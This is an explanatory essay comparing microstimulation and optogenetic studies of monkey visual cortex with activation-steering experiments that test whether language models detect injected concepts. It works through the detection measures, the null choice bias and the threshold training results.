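# Cortical stimulation in monkeys and the detection of internal interventions in language models

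## What cortical stimulation and activation steering do, and what it means to detect them

Microstimulation makes neurons fire by passing a small current, usually 5 to 80 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), through a fine electrode in the brain. Neuroscientists use it on the visual cortex of monkeys to find out which neurons contribute to what the animal sees. Activation steering is a comparable technique for language models. A researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations as it runs, which changes its output. Both techniques bypass the normal input (the eyes or the prompt) and alter the processing directly.

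Cortical stimulation has shifted monkeys' judgements of motion without any sign that the animals noticed, but monkeys with enough training reliably report very small currents. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models notice a similar intervention, by injecting a known concept and asking the model whether it detects anything. Comparing the two sets of experiments requires some physiology, a little algebra and some care about what "noticing" means.

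### Visual neurons and what a current does to them

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to some stimuli more than others (its tuning) and only to stimuli in one part of the visual field (its receptive field). In V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input, receptive fields near the centre of gaze are 0.5 to 2 degrees across; a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. V1 neurons signal simple properties such as the orientation, position and movement of a short bar. In the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, receptive fields are 10 to 30 degrees across and the neurons respond to large, complex shapes regardless of their size or exact position, according to *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*.

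A third area, MT, processes motion. The vast majority of its neurons are selective for direction (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004, *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*). Each fires most for motion in its preferred direction and less for motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Most MT neurons also have a preferred depth, so a site in MT rarely carries just one kind of information.

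Microstimulation works as a research tool because neurons with similar preferences tend to sit together. Neurons in MT form columns perpendicular to the cortical surface, each with one preferred direction of motion, so stimulating a column that prefers upward motion adds to the neural signal for upward motion. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes six face patches in each hemisphere of IT, full of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. An electrode excites many neurons at once, so if preferences were scattered at random, the current would excite a mixture that represented nothing in particular. Experimenters learn what a site prefers by first recording its responses to pictures or moving dots.

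Later studies showed that stimulation activates a sparse set of neurons, a few of them millimetres from the electrode, because the current excites axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, as well as cell bodies. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* describes how a spike that starts partway along an axon travels both forward to the synapses, where it can excite further neurons, and backward to the cell body, which may be some distance away. Early work had estimated that a single 40-microampere pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometres away, which implied a compact ball of active cells around the electrode tip. A computer model in *Stoney vs Histed* reconciles the two pictures. In the model, more current makes spikes start over a larger volume of tissue, while the cell bodies that fire fill roughly the same volume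 more densely. Recent simulations, such as the one in Jiang, Pancrazio and Smith (2026), *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, explicitly include the backward route. Stimulation also has an inhibitory effect. After the first spikes, the same neurons can fire less than usual for up to about 150 milliseconds.

Stimulation makes scattered cortical cells fire together in time with the pulses, a pattern that probably no picture would produce. This could make stimulation easier to notice, or it could stop the signal from being passed on. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, suspect that the effect differs by area. V1's response to ordinary images may be fairly local, somewhat like its response to a current, whereas normal activity in higher areas may be more spread out and more complex in time.

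Optogenetic stimulation uses light instead of current. Researchers inject a virus that delivers the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, to the neurons. They usually choose channelrhodopsin, a channel in the cell membrane that opens under blue light and lets in positive ions, which makes the neuron fire. Other opsins silence the cell. A promoter, a stretch of DNA placed ahead of the gene, influences which types of cell make the protein. In *Genetic Approaches for Neural Circuits Dissection in Non-human Primates*, Li and Liu (2023) call the specificity of promoters in monkeys relatively modest.

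Light is in principle more selective than current, because current excites whatever is near the electrode, especially fibres, while light acts mainly on the cell bodies of the chosen neurons. The difference can be smaller in practice. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2023), in *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation*, imaged the cortex of anaesthetised rats and found that brief light pulses also set off activity that spread a few millimetres. The response looked more like the response to current eight weeks after the virus injection than at three or four weeks. An animal that detects light in its cortex has therefore not necessarily detected something more natural or more precise than the effect of an electrode.

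### How steering changes a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. These vectors pass through dozens of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, partly from earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

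Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a steering vector that a researcher inserts at layer 40 normally carries forward to layer 60, along with everything the layers in between have computed from it.

To make a steering vector for a concept, the researcher runs the model on text that involves the concept and on text that does not, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts:

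v = a(concept) − a(baseline)

The subtraction removes much of what the two texts have in common, such as grammar and format, and leaves the difference. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) obtained an "all caps" vector this way from one prompt in capitals and a control prompt. To build a more systematic set of vectors, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" each of 50 words, took the activations at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

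Steering is then a single addition. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write it as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h′ is the altered version that the later layers receive, and α sets the strength.

Take a toy model with three numbers per token instead of thousands. Suppose the activations are (0.9, 0.2, 1.4) on text about the sea and (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) on neutral text. The steering vector is the difference, v = (0.4, −0.2, 1.2). Now the model is processing a sentence about tax law, and its residual stream at that layer is h = (1.0, 0.5, −0.3). With α = 2,

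h′ = (1.0 + 0.8, 0.5 − 0.4, −0.3 + 2.4) = (1.8, 0.1, 2.1)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The similarity between h and the sea vector is −0.04, so the sentence has practically nothing to do with the sea. The similarity between h′ and the sea vector is 0.91, so the later layers receive a state that is mostly "sea" but still contains the tax law.

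The researcher also chooses the layer and the tokens at which to inject. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection started just before the question and continued through the reply, and it worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The strength, α, needs tuning for each model. Lindsey mostly used 2, while Lederman and Mahowald went up to 6 for one open model and mainly used 7 to 10 for another. If α is too small, the injection has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish, much as too strong a current adds noise to the cortex.

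A researcher who steers a model knows exactly which activations changed and by how much, whereas one who stimulates cortex knows the current and the tuning of the site but has to infer which neurons fired. However, the label on a steering vector comes from the texts used to produce it, so calling v "the sea" is an interpretation. Researchers usually check it by seeing whether the steered model starts to write about the sea.

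### Measuring detection

The hit rate is how often a subject reports an intervention when there is one. It can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, which is how often the subject reports an intervention when there is none. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It answered yes on 42% of trials when a concept vector was active and on 20% of trials when no vector was active. If the false-alarm rate had also been 42%, the answers would have carried no information about the injection.

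Experimenters therefore mix in catch trials, which look the same to the subject but contain no intervention. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity*, Ortiz-Rios, Agayby and colleagues (2023) used equal numbers of three kinds of trial: a white disc on the screen, light on the monkey's V1, or nothing. The monkey looked at one target for "present" and at another for "absent".

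They summarised performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The model behind d′ assumes that every trial gives the subject some noisy internal evidence, that an intervention raises the average of this evidence, and that the subject says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. d′ is the size of the rise relative to the noise, and a d′ of 0 means no sensitivity. A cautious subject with 50% hits and 16% false alarms and a less cautious one with 69% and 31% both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally sensitive and differ only in their willingness to say yes. In *Optogenetic activation of visual thalamus generates artificial visual percepts*, tree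 shrews that detected light stimulation of the visual thalamus, a relay between eye and cortex, reached values of around 1 or more.

Lindsey's 42% and 20% give a d′ of 0.64. With a different prompt, which explained that the researcher might inject thoughts, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injection and named the right concept on only about 20% of trials, but it made no false alarms in 100 control trials. This second result is better evidence of detection despite the lower hit rate, because d′ would be above 1 even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which is roughly the upper 95% confidence limit for 100 trials without a false alarm.

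The number of control trials matters for the same reason. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials and 30 control trials on one model, Qwen3-235B. None of the control trials produced a false alarm, but if the true false-alarm rate were nearly 10%, 30 trials would still produce none one time in twenty.

Two-interval forced choice largely removes the effect of a subject's willingness to say yes. Each trial has two intervals, only one of which contains the intervention, and the subject has to say which. A subject that tends to say yes gains nothing, since it must pick exactly one interval on every trial. Guessing gives 50% correct, and 76% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1. A psychometric function plots how often the subject gives a particular answer as the strength of the stimulus varies. The detection threshold is the strength at which accuracy reaches a fixed level, often 75%.

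None of these measures shows why the subject said yes. The calculation of d′ assumes that the intervention changes the evidence but not the cut-off for saying yes. A vector added to the network that produces the answer might instead change the cut-off, making "yes" more likely without changing the evidence.

### Four questions about an intervention

"Did the subject notice?" bundles together questions that can have different answers:

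1. Does the intervention change behaviour?
2. Does the subject detect anything? (detection)
3. Can it name the content? (identification)
4. Can it tell that the cause was internal, and not an ordinary input? (source discrimination)

The answer to the first question can be yes while the others remain unanswered. When stimulation biases a monkey's judgement of moving dots, the monkey can only give answers about the dots, so it has no way to report that something else was odd.

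Language models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of them at any layer. Most of its wrong guesses were "apple". A model could also identify a concept without detecting the injection, as Lindsey illustrates with a thought experiment. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". It may correctly answer that it is thinking about love, but it may not have detected anything about its own state before producing the word. In the main test, Lindsey therefore first asks the model whether there is an injected thought, and counts a success only if the model reports one before mentioning the concept.

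Cicmil and Krug point out that most detection experiments show only whether the animal reported stimulation or its absence. Animals cannot name what they detect, and the nearest substitute is to have them tell two stimulations apart. The rats whose data Jiang and colleagues analysed did this by poking their noses into one of two ports. They averaged 85% correct when, by the model's estimate, the two patterns activated almost entirely separate volumes of cortex, and fell close to chance when the overlap exceeded 20%. Success at this task shows that the two stimulations differed for the rat, but not what either was like.

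Source discrimination is the hardest of the four to test, because the task has to give an internal cause and an ordinary one different correct answers. In the monkey experiment of Ortiz-Rios and colleagues, the animal earned juice for looking at the same target whether the trial contained a real disc or light on its cortex. The monkey would look there if the light looked to it like a faint disc, but also if the light felt like nothing it had ever seen and it had learned that the same response earned juice, so the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

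Language models raise a similar but less obvious difficulty. A model may answer yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" because it registers that something is off, even though the question asks about a specific cause. If every trial contains either an injection or nothing unusual, this model will score just as well as one that can tell where the oddity came from. The experiment would also need trials in which the text itself is strange. A steered model may also work out what happened by reading its own output, as a person might infer from their slurred speech that they are drunk. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because the route from the internal state to the report must not pass through words the model has already produced.

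"Foreign" here refers only to the fourth question. An intervention is foreign to a subject when the subject can tell it apart from the effects of its ordinary inputs. A monkey that mistakes stimulation of its cortex for a flash on the screen has detected the stimulation, and may even have identified a content, but the stimulation was not foreign to it.

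## Monkeys whose motion judgements were biased without sign of noticing

Around 1990 William Newsome's laboratory at Stanford University trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving, then stimulated MT with an electrical current while they watched. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, reported that the current changed the animals' answers. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, described the same experiment alongside two others that help explain why such a small current had any effect.

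### The random-dot task

Each dot in the display appears briefly before a partner dot replaces it. When all the partners land at random positions, the screen looks like static on an old television. The experimenter can instead place some or all of the partners at the same distance and in the same direction from the dots they replace, which creates motion in that direction. Coherence is the percentage of dots that share this motion. At low coherence, the direction is hard to make out.

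The monkey stares at a point in the middle of the screen while the dots move in a circular window to one side. After one or two seconds the dots and the point disappear and two small lights come on, one for each possible direction. The monkey answers by looking at one of the lights, and a correct answer earns a sip of liquid. Coherence varies from trial to trial, so some trials are close to guesswork and others are easy.

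Before each session the researchers recorded from the neurons at the electrode tip and matched the display to them, so that the monkey would use these neurons for the task if it used them at all. They placed the window over the neurons' receptive field and moved the dots at the neurons' preferred speed, in either the preferred or the null direction.

The two companion experiments gave good reason to think that the monkeys' motion judgements depended on MT. Destroying a few square millimetres of MT with a toxin raised the coherence a monkey needed by a factor of three to eight, but only on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. The same monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before. Newsome and colleagues also recorded from 60 single MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an observer could do by comparing each neuron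 with an otherwise identical imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, this observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. In one session, the neuron needed 4.4% coherence to reach 82% correct and the monkey needed 6.1%. A few MT neurons therefore carry about as much information about the dots as the whole animal uses, which makes it less surprising that disturbing a small group of them affects its judgements.

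### What 10 microamperes did

On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 a second, while the dots were on the screen. They chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. By older estimates of current spread, 10 microamperes directly excites neurons up to about 85 micrometres away, so the researchers expected to stimulate mostly a single column.

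The reward depended only on the dots. If the dots moved down and the current led the monkey to answer "up", it got no reward, so it had some incentive to resist the current.

The current nevertheless shifted the psychometric function, which here plots how often the monkey chose the preferred direction against the coherence of the dots. Coherence counts as positive for motion in the preferred direction and as negative for motion in the null direction. With the current on, the monkey gave more "preferred" answers at every coherence, so the whole curve moved to the left. A logistic function describes this well:

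P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁S + b₂C))

C is the coherence, and S is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. b₀ is any general leaning towards one answer, b₁ is the effect of the current, and b₂ is the effect of one unit of coherence. The ratio b₁/b₂ is the extra coherence that would have changed the answers as much as the current did.

In one session the shift was 7.7% coherence, and the monkey gave 43 more "preferred" answers than it did without current. In another session the shift was 20.1%, and the monkey gave 118 more. During stimulation at that second site, the monkey would have made about the same choices when a fifth of the dots moved in the null direction as it normally made when the dots moved at random.

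Newsome and colleagues stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. The effect was statistically significant at 18 of 38 sites in the first monkey, 9 of 16 in the second and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of these 30 sites, the shift was towards the preferred direction. If the current had only disturbed the monkey at random, shifts in either direction would have been equally common, and the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 3 in 100 million.

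About half the sites showed no clear effect. The electrode samples neurons only along the line it travels, so the researchers could not tell what a column 50 micrometres to the side preferred, and in some sessions they almost certainly stimulated the wrong columns as well. DeAngelis and Newsome later found another reason, in an experiment that Cicmil and Krug review. In two of the experiment's three monkeys, sites with no preferred depth produced the largest effects on direction judgements, while sites tuned to both direction and depth often had little effect.

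The current seems to have counted as evidence about motion in one particular place, rather than simply driving the eyes towards one of the lights. The positions of the lights varied widely between sessions, because they depended on the preferred direction and receptive field at each site, but the bias still followed the neurons' preference. The bias also shrank greatly or vanished when the researchers stimulated a site whose receptive field lay in a different part of the visual field from the dots. A general urge to answer "up" whenever the current was on should have persisted in that case.

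### Stronger currents, moved electrodes and other areas

Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 microamperes eliminated the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task, probably because the larger current reached columns with many different preferred directions, whose contributions cancelled. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also eliminated the bias. The preferred direction sometimes flips abruptly as the electrode advances. In one penetration, Newsome and colleagues stimulated two sites 250 micrometres apart, on either side of such a flip, and the two sites biased the monkey's answers in opposite directions.

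These results show that different currents in MT change a monkey's answers in different ways, not just by different amounts. A current of 10 microamperes adds a signal for one direction of motion, whereas 80 microamperes degrades the signals for all directions.

Other researchers have obtained the same kind of bias with other judgements. In one task the monkey sees two transparent sheets of dots moving in opposite directions, which together look like a rotating cylinder. The direction of rotation depends on which sheet is in front. Stimulating MT sites that prefer rightward motion biased the answer towards one rotation if the site preferred motion close to the viewer and towards the other if it preferred motion further away, so the site's preferred direction alone could not have predicted the bias.

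Arash Afraz and colleagues (2006) stimulated IT in monkeys trained to judge whether a picture showed a face. Stimulating sites with many face-selective neurons made the monkeys answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. According to Cicmil and Krug's summary, the current was 50 microamperes and lasted only 50 milliseconds, or ten pulses at 200 pulses a second. Ranulfo Romo and colleagues (1998) trained monkeys to feel two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and report which was faster. On some trials, the researchers replaced the second vibration with current pulses at the corresponding rate, delivered to the touch area of the cortex. The monkeys compared the two about as accurately as before. The current in this experiment replaced the stimulus, whereas in MT it only biased judgements of something that was really on the screen. But the monkeys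 needed to extract only a frequency from the pulses, so they could have answered correctly even if the pulses felt quite unlike a vibration.

### The null choice bias

None of this shows whether the monkeys noticed. The best-known argument that they did not comes from the trials *without* current.

During the MT sessions the monkeys began to lean towards the null direction, most obviously on unstimulated trials. Salzman and Newsome's group analysed this leaning in a longer study in 1992. It was absent when the same monkeys did the task with no stimulation trials mixed in. The researchers concluded that the monkeys were matching probabilities, trying to give the two answers about equally often because the two directions were correct equally often. The current was producing too many "preferred" answers, so the monkeys compensated by giving more "null" answers on all trials.

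A made-up example shows how much worse the monkey does with this strategy. Suppose the dots always move at 10% coherence, half the time in each direction, and the monkey gets 88% right without current. On half the trials, a current adds the equivalent of 10% coherence towards the preferred direction. When the dots move in the preferred direction, the current and the motion add up and the monkey is right 98% of the time. When the dots move in the null direction, the two cancel and the monkey can only guess. Its accuracy with the current on is therefore 74%. The logistic function above gives the following results for three ways of responding.

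| What the monkey does | Correct without current | Correct with current | Correct overall | "Preferred" answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no correction | 88% | 74% | 81% | 62% |
| Leans towards "null" on every trial, by half the effect of the current | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Leans towards "null" only when the current is on, by its full effect | 88% | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Leaning on every trial is better than not leaning, although it creates new errors on the trials without current. Leaning only on stimulated trials is better still and would remove the bias completely. The monkeys leaned on every trial (middle row). The argument is that if they could have told the two kinds of trial apart, they would have leaned only on stimulated trials (bottom row) and earned more.

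Cicmil and Krug simulated how the bottom row would look in real data from the cylinder task, and found that the curves with and without current would almost overlap. They note that nobody had observed such an overlap, and conclude that the animals did not discriminate between the two kinds of trial.

The data show that the monkeys did not *use* any difference between the trials. To conclude that they could not tell the trials apart, we must also assume that a monkey able to tell would have worked out what to do about it. That is not obvious, because in the example the better strategy gains only four extra correct answers per hundred trials. The monkey would also have to learn which answer the current biased it towards, and this changed whenever the researchers moved to a new site, which they did at least once a day.

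An experiment with the cylinder task tests this step directly. In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues found that stimulation of MT biased two monkeys' judgements less when a correct answer would earn a larger reward. At one site, the current had the same effect as adding 0.027 degrees of binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images that gives the cylinder its depth) when the reward was small, and 0.019 degrees when it was large. One possible explanation was that the monkeys did notice the current and tried harder to discount it when the reward was larger.

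To check, the researchers replaced the current with something one of the monkeys could hardly miss. On half the trials, they added a depth signal to the cylinder that biased the answer as the current had. Only on those trials, they changed all the dots from black to white. The monkey earned a reward only for the answer that would have been correct without the added signal. The added signal always favoured the same rotation, whereas the current had favoured different rotations at different sites. The monkey trained on this for 45,000 trials over ten days.

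The monkey's answers were still biased towards the added signal, even though it had a plain cue, plenty of practice, a consistent error to correct and a reward for correcting it. So a monkey can fail to compensate selectively even when the trials look obviously different. The null choice bias alone therefore can't show that the monkeys in the MT experiments were unable to detect the current.

This counterexample comes from a single monkey and relies on the researchers' assumption that the change of colour was as striking to the monkey as it is to people. The added depth was also actually on the screen, so to discount it, the monkey had to answer against what it saw. But if the current in MT looks like motion to a monkey, it would have to do the same to discount the current.

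When Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues used white dots in place of current as a control, the size of the reward made no difference to the bias, so they doubt that a strategy of discounting explains the original effect. In the model they prefer, the prospect of a larger reward strengthens the signals from the eyes before these combine with the signal from the electrode, so the current has relatively less influence. If this is correct, the brain processes the two signals at least somewhat differently. But this difference doesn't depend on the monkey deciding to treat stimulated trials as special, so it isn't evidence that the monkey noticed the stimulation.

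Cicmil and Krug have other reasons for thinking that the monkeys did not detect the current. Most of these experiments used 10 to 40 microamperes, which is less than monkeys can detect in these areas before long training. Practice at one site carries over only partly to another, so the daily change of site left the animals little chance to learn. A current may also be much harder to detect while moving dots are driving the same neurons than when the screen is blank. These reasons are probably stronger evidence than the null choice bias.

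They explain why a monkey would not have learned to detect the current under these conditions, but they don't show whether it could learn under better ones.

### Giving the monkey a way to express doubt

In the tasks so far, the monkey has to pick one direction or the other, however unsure it is. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) added a third option in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*. Two monkeys watched the random dots for 60 to 880 milliseconds and then waited. On a random half of the trials, a third target, the sure bet, appeared during the wait. Looking at it guaranteed 64% to 82% of the reward given for choosing the correct direction. A wrong choice of direction earned nothing and led to a delay of five or six seconds.

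The sure bet appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared, and the monkeys could not predict whether it would be offered, so they had to decide on a direction on every trial. They took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they declined it than when it was never offered, even at the same coherence. This means that their choice depended on how good the evidence was on that trial, not just on a rule such as "opt out when the dots look noisy".

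The researchers stimulated 32 sites in MT and 31 in MST, a neighbouring area that also processes motion. They collected 53,134 trials and applied currents of 5 to 10 microamperes on half of them. Each phase of a pulse lasted twice as long as in the 1990 experiment, so a 5-microampere pulse delivered as much charge as a 10-microampere pulse had then. As before, the correct answer depended only on the dots.

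The monkeys' rate of taking the sure bet varied from session to session, but within a session it was nearly the same with and without current, and if anything slightly lower with it. If the current had made the trial feel strange or confusing, they could have taken the sure bet more often when it was on.

The current did change when the monkeys opted out. Normally they took the sure bet most often around 0% coherence, where the direction was most ambiguous, and less often as the motion grew stronger either way. The current shifted this hump-shaped curve sideways. The monkeys opted out less when the dots moved in the preferred direction, as if the current had strengthened the motion, and more when the dots moved in the null direction, as if it had weakened the motion. Across the 63 sites, the shift in opting out closely tracked the shift in direction choices, with a correlation of 0.87. The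 monkeys still opted out most often where their direction choices were closest to 50:50.

This sideways shift is more informative than the unchanged average. As the example in the table shows, once a monkey leans towards "null" on every trial by half the effect of the current, it is right equally often with and without current. Even a monkey that recognised every stimulated trial would then have little reason to take the sure bet more often overall, but it would have a reason to take it on different trials. When the current is on and the dots move at random, the dots give no evidence of direction, and a monkey that knew this should take the sure bet. The monkeys in the experiment instead bet more readily on the preferred direction in such cases, which means they were confident in evidence that the electrode had supplied.

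### The added-motion control and the stronger current

To test whether the effect of stimulation exactly resembled real motion, Fetsch and colleagues ran 42 sessions without current. On half of the trials they added a fixed amount of coherence in one direction, between 5% and 40% depending on the session, but kept rewarding the answer that would have been correct without it. The results were largely the same as with stimulation. The curves for direction choices and for sure-bet choices shifted together, and the monkeys were still more accurate when they declined the sure bet.

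The current had two small but reliable effects that added motion did not. It made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to the motion of the dots, and it slightly lowered the peak of the opting-out curve. The researchers attribute both effects to extra noise in the signal from MT and MST.

It may seem odd that noise could make a monkey *more* confident. In their model, the brain adds up the evidence from moment to moment, starting from zero. Positive totals favour the preferred direction and negative totals the null direction. The average rate at which the total grows is

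drift = k(C + δ) + γ

where C is the coherence of the dots, k is the monkey's sensitivity, δ is the contribution of the current (zero on trials without it) and γ is the leaning that produces the null choice bias on all trials. Random noise comes on top. The sign of the final total determines the choice. The model also converts the total, together with the time taken, into the odds of being correct, and opts out if these odds are too low. In the main fit the cut-off corresponds to about a 65% chance of being right. When the dots move at random, totals normally stay close to zero and the model often opts out. Extra noise scatters the totals further from zero in both directions, so that more of them look like decent evidence and fewer lead to the sure bet.

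In the fitted model, the current was equivalent to 11.2% coherence and raised the variance of the evidence by about 24%. In the sessions with added motion, the variance rose by about 4%. This difference lets an experimenter with tens of thousands of trials tell the current from real motion, but a monkey would find that very hard if it had only the accumulated evidence from a single trial.

The monkeys may already have been choosing the sure bet as often as they were willing to, so that a loss of confidence could not have shown in their choices. To check this, the researchers ran a second block after the normal session at eight sites in one monkey, using 75 microamperes, ten times the usual current for those sites. The monkey became markedly worse at judging direction, and the proportion of sure bets rose from 0.45 without current to 0.49 with it. Most of the rise came at high coherence, where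 the monkey was normally confident.

The rise is modest, but it shows that the monkey could express lower confidence when the current lowered it. The monkey need not have noticed anything unusual about the stronger current to do this. A current that excites columns with many preferred directions dilutes the signal from the dots, which should make the monkey less confident for the same reason that weak motion does.

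### "The brain does not know that it is being stimulated"

Fetsch and colleagues use this sentence to describe, in ordinary language, an assumption they built into their model. They let the current change the evidence and its noise, but not how the model converts evidence into confidence or how low confidence has to be before the model opts out. We still need to ask how well the data support this assumption.

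The researchers estimated the effect of the current only from the sure bets on stimulated trials. They then used these estimates to predict the monkeys' direction choices on stimulated trials, without having fitted the model to those choices. The predictions were close. They also tried a version of the model in which the current could change the cut-off for opting out, but the main data did not justify the extra flexibility. So whatever part of the brain turns evidence about motion into confidence appears to respond to the current much as it responds to moving dots.

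Taken literally, though, the sentence covers much more than this. A monkey might notice a faint flash or an odd sensation while its choice of direction and its confidence still match the model's predictions exactly. Fetsch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the monkeys could detect the current, and they describe the monkeys as "unable or unwilling" to counteract it. They think that even if the monkeys did detect it, this did not disturb the process that sets confidence.

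They also find it noteworthy that the monkeys did not use the sure bet to indicate that something was peculiar, but the sure bet was poorly suited to that purpose. It gave less juice than a correct answer, and nothing in the training linked it to peculiar trials. A monkey that found a trial odd but still expected to be right would have lost juice by choosing it. The experiment measured the monkeys' confidence in their judgements about the dots, and by that measure stimulation had an effect like that of real motion. It did not test whether they could have reported the stimulation itself.

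Cicmil and Krug propose training a monkey to detect current at a particular MT site with nothing on the screen, then stimulating the same site while the monkey judges a moving display. If the monkey could now pick out the stimulated trials, it might apply its correction to those trials alone, and the bias would disappear. If the bias remained, the current would still be merging with the visual signal even though the monkey had learned to report it. The experiment with the white dots makes this second outcome harder to interpret, because a monkey may recognise a stimulated trial and still be unable to exclude the added motion from its judgement.

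## Monkeys trained to detect stimulation, and what human patients report

In John Maunsell's laboratory, the monkeys' only task was to detect the current, which the monkeys in the motion experiments were not rewarded for noticing. After thousands of practice trials, Maunsell's monkeys detected currents about as weak as those that had biased motion judgements when applied to MT.

### The two-interval task

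*Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* (Cone, Ni and colleagues, 2018) describes the laboratory's method in detail. A monkey first learns to detect a small, blurred white spot. It stares at a point on a grey screen while two tones mark two 250-millisecond intervals, separated by half a second. The spot appears in one of the intervals at random. Two targets then appear, and the monkey looks at the upper one if the spot was in the first interval and the lower one if it was in the second. It gets juice for a correct answer. The monkey doesn't have to indicate where the spot was or what it looked like.

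Once the monkey does this reliably, the researchers replace the spot with 50 pulses of current through an electrode in V1 and keep everything else the same. A computer sets the current for each trial based on the monkey's answers so far, so that most trials fall near the threshold, the current at which the monkey is correct about 82% of the time. One measurement takes about 100 trials, and the current never exceeds 50 microamperes.

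Asking a monkey which interval contained the stimulation, rather than whether there was any, probably makes a large practical difference. Cone and colleagues found a threshold below 50 microamperes at every one of more than 250 sites in V1. Another group, which used a yes/no task and currents of up to 92 microamperes, could not measure a threshold at 74 of its 82 electrodes. Cone and colleagues attribute this partly to the yes/no task, in which a cautious monkey can keep answering "no" to faint sensations. The other group also based some thresholds on as few as 20 responses and rewarded answers near the threshold at random, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But a monkey that fails to report a current in a yes/no task may still have had some evidence of it.

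### Thresholds in five visual areas

Murphey and Maunsell (2007) measured two monkeys' detection thresholds in V1, V2, V3A, MT and IT, using a two-interval task. V2 and V3A are intermediate areas that receive much of their input from V1. After extensive training, the monkeys detected small currents in all five areas. Cicmil and Krug report that the thresholds rose from about 6 microamperes in V1 to about 11 in IT, where detection also depends on the picture the monkey is looking at. This is a narrow range for areas with such different functions.

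The thresholds lie on either side of the 10 microamperes that Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed through MT. The pulses came at the same rate in both experiments, but the stimulation lasted at least a second in the motion task instead of a quarter of a second, which should if anything have made it easier to detect. So the current that shifted the monkeys' motion judgements was about as strong as one that a practised monkey can detect, and its small size can't explain why they gave no sign of noticing it. These monkeys had not been trained to detect stimulation, and they were busy judging moving dots.

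### What changes with practice

Ni and Maunsell (2010) tracked how monkeys learned to detect stimulation of V1. The monkeys at first needed about 50 microamperes to detect it, and over a few thousand trials the threshold fell to about 5 microamperes, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*. Each monkey practised on a patch of cortex about 3 millimetres across, corresponding to one small part of the visual field.

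After the monkeys learned to detect the current, they were worse at detecting faint visual stimuli in that part of the field. Retraining on the visual task brought their vision there back to its original level, and the threshold for the current rose again.

The recovery suggests that repeated stimulation did not simply damage the tissue, since damage would explain why vision got worse but not why it recovered. The trade-off also suggests that the current and the visual stimuli produce different patterns of activity in V1. If the patterns were the same, practice with one should have helped with the other. Apparently a small piece of cortex cannot pass on both kinds of signal with full sensitivity at the same time.

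Only a little of the learning carried over to new sites. Each monkey failed to detect even a 50-microampere current on more trials at its first V1 site than at later sites.

One of two possible explanations for the improvement is that the monkey at first has no access to the signal. On this account, the current makes V1 neurons fire, but until practice changes the connections, their activity either doesn't reach the parts of the brain that choose the response or reaches them in a form they can't use. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity* suggests why new connections might be necessary, using the example of the rodent cortex that processes whisker touch. A touch first excites layer 4 of this cortex, then the layers above it, and then layer 5. An electrode or a light can excite the other layers directly, so the activity arrives by a route that the circuit does not normally handle.

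Alternatively, the monkey may feel something from the beginning but not connect it with juice. It has learned to look for a spot of light, so if the current produces a very different sensation, the monkey may ignore it until it learns through practice that this sensation also leads to juice.

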